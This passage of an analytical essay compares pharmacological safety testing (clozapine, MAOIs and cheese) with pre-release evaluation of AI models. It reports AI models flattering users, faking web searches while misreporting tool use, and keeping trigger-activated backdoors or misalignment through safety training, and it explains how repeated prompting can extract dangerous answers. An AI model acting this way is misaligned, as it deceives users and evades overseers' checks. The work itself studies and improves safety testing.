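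This is good evidence that brief sampling loses information, because the missed effects were mostly changes in movement, which the standard test also scores. It is weaker evidence that continuous recording would protect volunteers. All three compounds were known failures, so the results can't show how often the new method would flag a safe compound. Reduced movement at night is also a different effect from a seizure. Sillito and colleagues claim only that the antimalarial result would probably have led to further studies, and they doubt that the glutamate result would have changed the decision to proceed. Some of the team work for the company that makes the recording system, although the people who analysed the data did not know which compound was which.

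### How OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of quality. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gives an unusually full account of how the update passed its tests.

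OpenAI checked its models in several ways before release. It ran them on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to each model to see how it felt to use, which they called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and patterns of use with those of users who kept the old one.

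The fixed tests of the April update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests that could affect a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Managers had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague unease, and they decided to release the update.

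The fault was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The A/B test might have exposed the fault, but it also counted such ratings, so it shared a bias with the training that had helped cause the fault. An addictive drug would similarly do well in a trial that asked patients only whether they liked it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully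 considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The vibe check is the most like Irwin's procedure, because an experienced person watches the subject and judges its general condition. It was also the only check that gave a warning. That is a reason to take such observers seriously, but a single case cannot show how reliable they are, and nobody has published how often OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Irwin also gave his observers a form listing the signs to look for, which OpenAI's testers lacked. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that it would block a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B results are good.

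### Forecasting a model's behaviour in use

A single miss does not show how often pre-release tests mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. To measure the gap, a developer has to write down a forecast before release and check it afterwards. Researchers at OpenAI described an early form of this method, called "production evaluations", in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI followed it in 2026 with a larger study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

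The researchers take real conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades these replies for known faults, and the share with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the two rates.

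The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 kinds of fault, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared their forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards and builds from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They also compared them with a baseline forecast that each fault would be as common as it had been in the previous model.

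When the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7, little better than chance. All 13 cases concern disallowed content, the only kind of fault that Challenging Prompts covers.

| Models compared | Content of reply | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Simulated rate per 100,000 | Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts |
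|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Hate | 11.4, then 38.0 | 12.2, then 20.2 | 11.7%, then 15.9% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2, then 19.7 | 26.1, then 14.3 | 1.8%, then 4.1% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0.1, then 2.0 | 0.7, then 1.3 | 0%, then 0% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0, then 88.7 | 56.2, then 37.8 | 6.6%, then 3.9% |

Challenging Prompts predicted the wrong direction of change for violent wrongdoing. On extremism, every model had a perfect score while the real rate rose and fell, so the clean result was no more informative than many of those from the Irwin test. The simulation predicted the wrong direction only for sexual content, where Challenging Prompts was also wrong.

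The forecasts of actual rates are less impressive than they first appear. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 combinations of fault and release, but some faults are always far more common than others, and assuming no change would capture much of that pattern too. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption on 11 of 20 faults and was no better on average. Among the 11 faults whose rates changed a lot, it beat the assumption on 8, but a developer does not know in advance which faults those will be.

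According to the study's record of its forecasts and corrections, the team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved the method and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, were not significantly better than either alternative. The team later found errors in its figures for both alternatives, and correcting them made the simulation look worse by comparison. It reports all of this openly, which few developers do for any safety test.

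The researchers' largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so a change in what users were asking could not explain them. The main cause was that the software around the model in the simulation differed from the software in real use. Without that difference, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

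Even a perfect forecast would not stay accurate for long. The rate of a typical fault varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changes a model's standing instructions after release. Bürger and colleagues gave this instability as a reason for caution about comparing AI systems with drugs.

Outside testers cannot see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Most forecasts came within a factor of about ten of the real rate, which is enough to separate common faults from rare ones. But for six faults linked to tool use and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat is mostly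 short chats and contains little work of that kind.

Such work is hard to simulate because each step depends on files and services outside the conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had another model imitate those services, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with Codex. At first, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from the date of that session, past responses from the tools and read-only access to online services.

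### Whether the two fields fail for the same reason

Testers in both fields score a list of outcomes drawn up beforehand, so they miss harms that are not on it. Irwin's form has no entry for headache, and OpenAI's tests had none for sycophancy. Simulating a model's replies only partly solves this, because the faults that Sheahan and Carroll list include emotional reliance but not flattery. Detecting another case like GPT-4o's would depend on a separate step in which a model searches the simulated replies for new kinds of fault. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues say that this search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that is one example, and they identified it afterwards.

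Brief sampling causes trouble in both fields. The home-cage study shows that people observing rats stop watching too soon. AI developers can collect enough replies for all but very rare harms, but they look at short stretches of conversation. The simulation generates a single reply. Adding turns did not improve its forecasts in early trials, but those forecasts concerned faults that a grader can see in one message, not effects that build up over months of use.

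The fields differ most in what they test in place of real use. Mead and colleagues found no link between tiredness in rats and in people, and better cages may not produce one. An AI developer tests the same model that it will release, and only the users and the surrounding software are artificial. Engineers can make these more realistic, as the Codex work showed, and models find it much harder to detect a test built from real conversations. Predicting what a model will do in use is therefore easier than predicting a drug's effects on people from its effects on rats.

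But OpenAI's problem is also narrower. Its studies compare the model's replies before release only with its replies afterwards, whereas Mead and colleagues compared rats with people who could say they felt sick or tired.

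## Clozapine and rare model failures

Testers usually rely on earlier drugs or models to decide which outcomes to score. In the 1960s, psychiatry almost lost clozapine because of this habit. The drug is now the standard treatment for schizophrenia that other drugs do not relieve. Clozapine then turned out to destroy some patients' white blood cells, a harm too rare for an ordinary trial to detect. AI developers face both problems. As in the first mapping, the model takes the place of the drug.

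### The catalepsy test

An animal with catalepsy stays in whatever posture someone puts it in. To test a drug for this effect, an experimenter stands a dosed rat upright with its forepaws on a horizontal bar and times how long it takes to remove them. In a typical version, from *A PDE10A inhibitor CPL500036 is a novel agent modulating striatal function*, the bar is 7.5 cm above the cage floor, and the experimenter times the rat for up to 30 seconds every half hour for four hours. Other rats receive haloperidol, which reliably causes catalepsy, to check that the test works.

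The early antipsychotics caused catalepsy in rats and extrapyramidal effects, such as stiffness and tremor, in patients. Many researchers came to think that a drug could not relieve psychosis without causing extrapyramidal effects. In *A Historical Perspective of Clozapine* (1999), the German psychiatrist Hanns Hippius traces this belief partly to Paul Janssen, who held that an effective compound had to cause catalepsy. Until the mid-1970s, according to *Rethinking Clozapine*, companies chose new antipsychotics mainly by their chemical structure and their ability to cause catalepsy.

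Some psychiatrists looked for the same sign in patients. Hippius describes a handwriting test, introduced by a German researcher named Haase, in his interview with Healy, *The founding of the CINP and the discovery of clozapine*. Patients wrote out a nursery rhyme before treatment and again every day. If their writing shrank, as it does in Parkinson's disease, Haase took this side effect to mean that the dose was high enough to work.

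The belief fitted the drugs then in use. About a dozen new antipsychotics reached the American market between 1955 and 1970, and all of them made animals stiff, according to Gilbert Honigfeld, who later led clozapine's American development and tells its story in Statecraft's *How to Treat Schizophrenia*. But companies had picked these drugs partly because they caused catalepsy, so the drugs were unlikely to provide evidence against the belief. Hippius and his colleagues in Berlin ran a fairer test by lowering the dose. They found that some patients did very well without any extrapyramidal effects, although Hippius concedes that the studies were very simple.

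### Why researchers doubted clozapine

In 1958 the Swiss company Wander began testing compounds related to imipramine, hoping to find more antidepressants. Some of the compounds acted like antipsychotics instead. One was clozapine, which barely caused catalepsy, and pharmacologists who followed Janssen's rule described its profile as "defective".

Clozapine's critics had other reasons for doubt. *The story of antipsychotics* describes a 1962 trial that found the drug ineffective. Hippius took up the human trials in 1966, and his group and several Swiss and Austrian groups found that it worked. But many of these studies were not blind, and most appeared only in German. When Sandoz, a larger company, took over Wander, Hippius travelled to Basel to argue for clozapine. He remembers the staff replying that they did not believe it worked, because it had no extrapyramidal effects. He was recalling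 this decades later, but Honigfeld also reports that the field thought such a drug impossible. Honigfeld chose his job at Sandoz in 1973 because the company had an antipsychotic that did not make laboratory animals rigid.

The pharmacologist Salvatore Enna explains in *Behavioral Sciences and Drug Discovery* why tests of this kind keep finding similar drugs. Researchers often build an animal test around behaviour that an existing drug produces or changes. Such a test models that drug's action, so a new compound that passes will probably act on cells in the same way. The forced swim test for antidepressants has the same weakness. Experimenters put a rat in a cylinder of water and time how long it struggles before it floats. *From Struggling (With) Screening Tests to Mouse Models of Depression‐Relevant Neurobehavioral States* (Pryce, 2026) argues that the test detects drugs with one known antidepressant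 mechanism, but that hundreds of papers have wrongly treated floating as a sign of despair.

A common standard for animal models of depression addresses this risk. Van den Berg (2022) explains in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* that a model with good predictive validity must correctly identify treatments "of pharmacologically diverse types", without missing effective drugs or passing ineffective ones. The catalepsy test had a good record in 1960, but only on drugs of much the same type. Researchers still use it today, mainly to check whether a new drug may cause movement disorders, so a positive result now counts against the drug.

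### Benchmarks and planted flaws

AI developers also build tests from past failures. OpenAI did this with Challenging Prompts, but the results poorly predicted how models behaved in real use. Benchmark designers often reuse older questions, so new benchmarks can have the same weaknesses.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how carefully designers establish that their benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models.

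| Feature | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused data from earlier benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Compared results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often had this problem because people disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" covers. Bean and colleagues also show how a reused test can mislead. A school mathematics competition that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark made from its questions would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

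These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. They also describe only what the papers contain, so a benchmark may still be good even if its paper gave no evidence of validity. Pharmacologists could trust the avoidance test because they had compared its results with what happened in patients. A benchmark needs a similar comparison, or an argument that its questions represent the ability being tested, and almost half of the papers contained neither.

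Researchers sometimes test an auditing tool by deliberately training a flaw into a model, such as a hidden goal, and checking whether the tool can find it. This is useful because they know the right answer. But if they tune the tool until it finds nine out of ten planted flaws, they have only shown that it can find flaws like those, much as the catalepsy test could pick out drugs like chlorpromazine. The score is weak evidence that the tool would find a flaw that arose in some other way during ordinary training.

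Developers could learn more by holding back a whole type of flaw while they tune the auditing tool, then asking a separate team to plant flaws of that type by a different method. This test would still cover only flaws that somebody had thought of, so a good result would justify moderate confidence at most.

This kind of mistake has different consequences in the two fields. The catalepsy test counted against clozapine, a good drug, and patients waited years for it. In AI evaluation, an audit that misses an unfamiliar flaw lets a bad model pass.

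### The Finnish cases

Clozapine's common side effects appeared early in human trials. At low doses, some healthy volunteers' blood pressure fell so far that they fainted. Honigfeld brought together doctors who had used the drug in other countries, and they agreed to start patients on very small doses and increase them gradually. Doctors still do this.

Agranulocytosis took longer to appear. This severe loss of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, can make an ordinary infection fatal. In 1975 the Finnish authorities reported eight cases among about 2,000 patients taking clozapine. Hippius and Lyman and McCutcheon both report eight deaths. *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* gives a final count of ten cases, seven of them fatal, among about 3,000 patients. That is one case in 300, compared with an estimate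 of roughly one in 3,700 for other countries at the time.

Sandoz withdrew clozapine from sale and stopped its controlled trials. The main American trial had enrolled 151 of a planned 300 patients.

### How clozapine came back

Patients who had done well on clozapine relapsed without it, and protests from German psychiatrists persuaded Sandoz to make it available again in a few countries under strict controls. Hippius says he convinced the company by arguing that similar drugs caused agranulocytosis just as often. That claim was wrong, and *Drug-Induced Idiosyncratic Agranulocytosis* lists clozapine among the drugs with the highest rates. In the United States, Sandoz kept supplying patients who had no alternative.

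Sandoz staff in Basel eventually collected about 200 reports of agranulocytosis in clozapine patients from around the world. The reports showed that regular blood tests could detect the fall in white cells early enough for doctors to stop the drug and the patient to recover. Most of the patients who died had been diagnosed too late.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then agreed to consider clozapine on demanding terms. Paul Leber, its official in charge of psychiatric drugs, wanted a trial only in patients who had not been helped by at least three earlier drugs. These patients first took a high dose of haloperidol for six weeks, and anyone who improved had to leave the study. Clozapine also had to beat chlorpromazine, although the law required only that a new drug be effective. It did so in the double-blind trial that followed, published in 1988. The FDA approved clozapine the next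 year, and American doctors had to monitor patients' blood.

Monitoring does not prevent agranulocytosis. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring* summarises a review of 108 studies with almost 450,000 patients. The review found agranulocytosis in 0.9% of them, and it was as common after monitoring began in 1990 as before. But only one patient in 7,700 died of it, compared with about one in 430 in Finland. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of monitoring, since the Finnish cases attracted attention because there were so many. Even so, given what the Basel reports had shown, stopping the drug early plausibly explains much of the improvement.

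American pharmacies later had to confirm a patient's blood test before dispensing the drug, and the most recent programme of this kind dated from 2015, according to The Medical Letter (2025). The FDA stopped enforcing the programme in February 2025 (*Information on Clozapine*, 2025) and formally ended it on 13 June. To explain the decision, the FDA (2025) cited 20 years of data and evidence that doctors now understood the risk better. Patients and carers had also told the agency that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. The FDA removed the registration and reporting requirements but still recommends the blood tests, because the risk, though highest in the first 18 weeks, never falls to zero.

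None of these decisions depended on knowing why clozapine harms white blood cells. Researchers suspect that the body converts it into a short-lived, reactive molecule, and they have linked the harm to certain immune genes, but the explanation is still unconfirmed. Clozapine became usable because doctors could detect the harm early enough to stop treatment.

### How many tests a rare harm requires

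If each patient has the same independent chance *p* of a reaction, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A trial of 100 patients therefore has about a 37% chance of missing a reaction that affects 1% of patients (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and a trial of 300 has about a 5% chance. In general, testers need about 3/*p* patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

| Rate of harm | Patients or tests | Chance of seeing no case |
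|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 300, as in Finland | 300 | 37% |
| 1 in 300, as in Finland | 900 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 5% |

The halted American trial compared clozapine with chlorpromazine. If half of the planned 300 patients had received clozapine, and the risk had been as high as in Finland, there would have been a 61% chance of no agranulocytosis cases in the trial. A single case might have looked like bad luck.

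The problem is larger for AI models because people use them so much. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Over 100 million uses, the model should give about 100 such answers.

A developer can generate three million replies, far more than the number of patients a drug company could ever recruit for a trial, but judging the replies is difficult. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms in a sample with only three dangerous replies. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A harm tied to one specific trigger may never appear in tests that lack that trigger, however many are run.

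### Forecasting failures that have not appeared

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to get more information from tests that a model passes. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that produced a refusal in one test might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it either by sampling many replies or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.

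Most of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to produce the harmful answer, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain worse ones. The method predicts how quickly the worst prompt's probability rises as the set grows. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If every further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by another third, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

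In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly along a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *S*(ψ) is that share, and *a* and *b* are constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they extend the line to the point where *S*(ψ) = 1/*n*. The assumption of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, but the data may not satisfy it.

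They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, so the researchers could make a forecast from a small set and check it against a larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real probability. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, because the forecasts outside that range were often far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

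Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, though a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. This experiment is better evidence for the method, but it covered one model and 10,000 prompts for each substance.

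The method also shows how someone who keeps trying different prompts can get a harmful answer from a model that almost always refuses, even if no single prompt works reliably. If the elicitation probabilities of *n* prompts are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). With 100,000 prompts that each succeed once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is about 63%.

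Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts to at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Forecasting from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses would mean extrapolating ten times further. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. OpenAI's later simulations partly address this second problem by using prompts from actual users. But they count faults in the simulated replies and do not extrapolate to rarer ones. Combining the two methods would be a natural next step, although new kinds of use would still be hard to forecast.

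Pharmacologists have no equivalent of an elicitation probability, because they cannot repeat a patient's first dose. An AI developer can therefore learn more before release about rare failures that depend on chance than Sandoz could have learned from any trial of practical size.

After release, the advantage is less clear. Doctors who see a falling white cell count usually have time to stop clozapine before the patient becomes seriously ill, but a model's dangerous answer may do harm as soon as someone reads it. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real prompts, so that a developer can see when a model is getting close to a failure. That would be the nearest equivalent to a blood test, but they have not tried it on a model in public use.

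## Antidepressants and cheese, harms that appear only under one condition

Some harms appear only under a condition that testers may never create. Monoamine oxidase inhibitors (MAOIs), which were early antidepressants, could cause a stroke, but usually only in a patient who had just eaten certain foods. In the first mapping, where the AI model is the drug, the food corresponds to a trigger, something in a prompt that brings out behaviour the model does not otherwise show.

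### From tuberculosis to depression

In 1952 doctors at Sea View Hospital in New York gave tuberculosis patients a new drug, iproniazid. According to TIME, the patients became happy, ate ravenously and started dancing in the wards. Doctors soon gave up most uses of the drug because of side effects such as dizziness and inflamed nerves.

By then psychiatrists had tranquillisers for agitated patients but little for depressed ones. In 1957 Nathan Kline and two colleagues at Rockland State Hospital tried iproniazid on 14 patients whose depression had no known physical cause. Twelve improved, including some whom no other treatment had helped. The trial had no comparison group, but drug companies soon developed more drugs of the same kind. One of them, tranylcypromine, went on sale in Britain in 1960 as Parnate.

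### How Blackwell came to suspect cheese

The warning signs appeared before the antidepressants did. *Hypertensive Interactions Between Monoamine Oxidase Inhibitors and Foodstuffs* (Blackwell, Marley and colleagues, 1967) traces them to a 1955 study of iproniazid in tuberculosis, in which 4 of 42 patients had attacks of throbbing headache and high blood pressure. Although this was almost one patient in ten, nobody pursued the cause. By early 1963 doctors had reported more than 40 such cases, several with bleeding in the brain or heart failure.

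Barry Blackwell, who tells the story in his essay *Adumbration*, was then a 28-year-old trainee psychiatrist at the Maudsley Hospital in London. At lunch he overheard colleagues discussing a young woman with a haemorrhage around the brain. He asked whether she was taking Parnate, and she was. His family doctor knew of two similar cases, so Blackwell wrote to *The Lancet* to suggest that the side effect might be more common than it seemed.

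Two weeks later G. E. F. Rowe, a hospital pharmacist in Nottingham, wrote to Blackwell. Rowe's wife had twice had the same symptoms after eating cheese, though butter and milk had no effect on her. Blackwell was sceptical. He and a colleague took Parnate for a week and then ate cheddar from the hospital cafeteria, with no ill effects. But the hospital menu showed that the young woman had eaten cheese flan on the night of her haemorrhage. Blackwell then saw a woman at home with a severe headache after a cheese sandwich, and learned of two patients in adjacent beds who had developed headaches after eating cheese.

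Blackwell finally asked a patient on Parnate to eat cheese while he measured her blood pressure, an experiment he now thinks was perhaps unethical. For two hours nothing happened. Ten minutes after he left, a nurse called to ask whether she could give the patient aspirin for a headache. He found her blood pressure dangerously high, though it came down within 45 minutes without treatment.

Blackwell published 12 cases later that year, 8 of them in patients who had eaten cheese. The manufacturer's medical director called the findings "unscientific and premature". The criticism was partly fair, since cheese is a common food and many healthy people would also have eaten it that day. The experiment on the patient was better evidence, because Blackwell had given the patient cheese and then observed the effect.

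### How the cheese reaction works

Van den Eynde, Gillman and Blackwell (2022), in *The Prescriber's Guide to the MAOI Diet*, set out the mechanism, which runs as follows.

1. Bacteria in ageing or spoiling food convert the amino acid tyrosine into tyramine.
2. In someone who takes no MAOI, the enzyme monoamine oxidase destroys most of the tyramine in the gut and liver.
3. An MAOI blocks the enzyme, so much more tyramine enters the bloodstream, and nerve endings take it up.
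4. Inside the nerve endings, tyramine pushes noradrenaline, a signalling molecule that narrows blood vessels, out of storage.
5. Blood pressure rises, usually 30 to 60 minutes after the meal, and stays high for one to three hours.

Small amounts of tyramine have almost no effect, because some of the enzyme still works. Once there is more tyramine than the remaining enzyme can break down, blood pressure climbs steeply. Many patients would need more than 40 mg in a meal to reach a systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) of 180, but a sensitive patient may have a noticeable rise after 10 mg on an empty stomach.

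Blackwell and a dairy researcher measured the tyramine in samples of cheddar that looked identical and found widely different amounts. This explains much of what had confused doctors, because a patient could have a crisis after one piece of cheese and none after the next. The cheese that Blackwell himself ate without ill effect may have contained little tyramine, and a tester who did not know the explanation could easily have taken that result as evidence that cheese was safe.

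### What the explanation made possible

A warning about cheese helped before anyone had worked out the details. *Vascular Crises Associated with Monoamine-Oxidase Inhibitors*, published in 1964, covers 692 courses of treatment with these drugs. Before 7 September 1963, 8.4% of patients had an acute crisis. After that date doctors told patients to avoid cheese, and the figure fell to 3.3%. These figures compare two periods and do not come from a controlled trial, but 5 of the 8 later crises occurred in patients who had eaten cheese despite the warning.

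Two of the other three cases followed large amounts of cream, and the 1964 report proposed warning patients about cream too. Doctors had only case reports to go on, so the lists of suspect foods kept growing, and an international survey of diets once counted as many as 70. Tyramine gave doctors a way to check these foods, because a chemist can measure it without risking a patient. High levels indicate fermentation or spoilage, so fresh cream is an unlikely cause and badly stored meat or fish is a likely one. Van den Eynde and colleagues now recommend avoiding only a small number of foods, partly because better hygiene has lowered the tyramine in most of them.

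Knowing the mechanism also helps doctors identify drugs that are dangerous with these antidepressants. Amphetamine and related compounds release noradrenaline as tyramine does, so they can cause the same kind of crisis even if the patient has eaten no cheese.

Chemists later found that monoamine oxidase has two forms, A and B. *Antidepressant Drugs Effects on Blood Pressure* explains that the gut wall relies mainly on form A. A drug that leaves enough of form A working there should therefore carry less risk. Several treatments now do this in different ways.

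| Treatment | Effect on the enzyme | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| Phenelzine, tranylcypromine, isocarboxazid | Block both forms irreversibly | Needed |
| Selegiline tablets, up to 10 mg a day | Block mainly form B; used for Parkinson's disease | Not needed |
| Selegiline tablets, 30–60 mg a day | Block both forms; used for depression | Needed |
| Selegiline skin patch, lowest dose | Drug enters through the skin and avoids its first pass through the liver | Not needed |
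| Selegiline skin patch, higher doses | More of the drug reaches the enzyme | Needed |
| Moclobemide | Blocks form A reversibly | Not needed |

Van den Eynde and colleagues consider moclobemide, one of the safer designs, less effective than the older drugs in severe depression that has resisted other treatment. Patients could still take the older drugs if they restricted their diet, although Blackwell recalls that prescriptions for Parnate fell abruptly after the discovery.

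### Why knowing about the enzyme was not enough

Most of the explanation for the cheese reaction was in print before the first depressed patient took an MAOI. Physiologists showed in 1909 that tyramine raises blood pressure. In 1911, a doctor who injected it into people to calibrate a blood-pressure gauge worried that it might cause a brain haemorrhage. The enzyme that MAOIs block was originally named tyramine oxidase, in 1928. In 1952, the biochemist Hermann Blaschko wrote that in the gut it keeps substances like tyramine in food out of the blood. The same year, Albert Zeller's group found that iproniazid blocks the enzyme.

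One experiment came very close to revealing the harm. Griesemer, Barsky and colleagues (1953), in *Potentiating Effect of Iproniazid on the Pharmacological Action of Sympathomimetic Amines*, injected tyramine into anaesthetised cats before and after giving them iproniazid. They recorded blood pressure and the contraction of the nictitating membrane, a cat's third eyelid. Two hours after iproniazid, tyramine made the eyelid contract far more strongly but raised blood pressure no more than before.

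Griesemer and colleagues suggested that repeated injections had worn out the blood-pressure response and hidden the effect. Injecting the tyramine into a vein may also have mattered, because it then does not first pass through the gut and liver, where the enzyme normally destroys tyramine from food. The researchers had the right drug and were testing it with tyramine, but they were studying what the enzyme does to injected amines and had no reason to give the cats tyramine in food such as cheese.

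Blackwell argues that a company planning to sell an enzyme blocker should have asked where else in the body the enzyme occurs and what it does there. This is sound advice, though easier to give in hindsight. The enzyme acts on many substances, and someone had to connect one of them with food, blood pressure and the headaches seen in the clinic. The clinical observations came first, and researchers learned from them which part of the biochemistry mattered.

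### Models with a trigger

AI researchers have built models with this kind of fault to see whether safety training removes it. In the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, then gave them standard safety training and tested them again. The hidden behaviour survived, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. In some cases, training against examples of bad behaviour taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer but still had the fault.

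The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such a fault, but it doesn't measure how often one arises by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) addresses that second question by studying models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code. Such training can make a model misbehave much more widely, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Developers have proposed several remedies, including mixing in good examples and adding more good training afterwards. These remedies worked on standard test questions, but the misbehaviour often returned when a question resembled the bad training data.

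In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mostly harmless recipes, with poisonous ingredients only in the fish recipes. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when they said they were bored on a road trip. In another experiment, the training mixtures included insecure code, and fewer than 0.4% of the answers to standard questions were misaligned. For two of the mixtures, asking for answers in a format that resembled code raised this to between 22% and 25%.

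Some triggers were much harder to guess. One remedy, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, in the hope that the model will not show it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned to answer as Hitler, using an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler, but telling it *never* to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. A tester who tried only phrases similar in meaning to the original instruction would have missed this trigger.

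A released model may have a trigger that nobody planned. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. CrowdStrike, a security company, asked the model to write programs, sometimes adding irrelevant details about the customer. Without such details, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did.

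CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of details with 250 replies each, so chance could produce one gap of that size. Stronger evidence is that the details with significant effects included mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, which the Chinese government probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike does not know the cause, but thinks it is more likely to be an unintended effect of political training than a plan to produce bad code. It also notes that it could test for such biases because they were fairly easy to anticipate.

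### Harmless alone, harmful together

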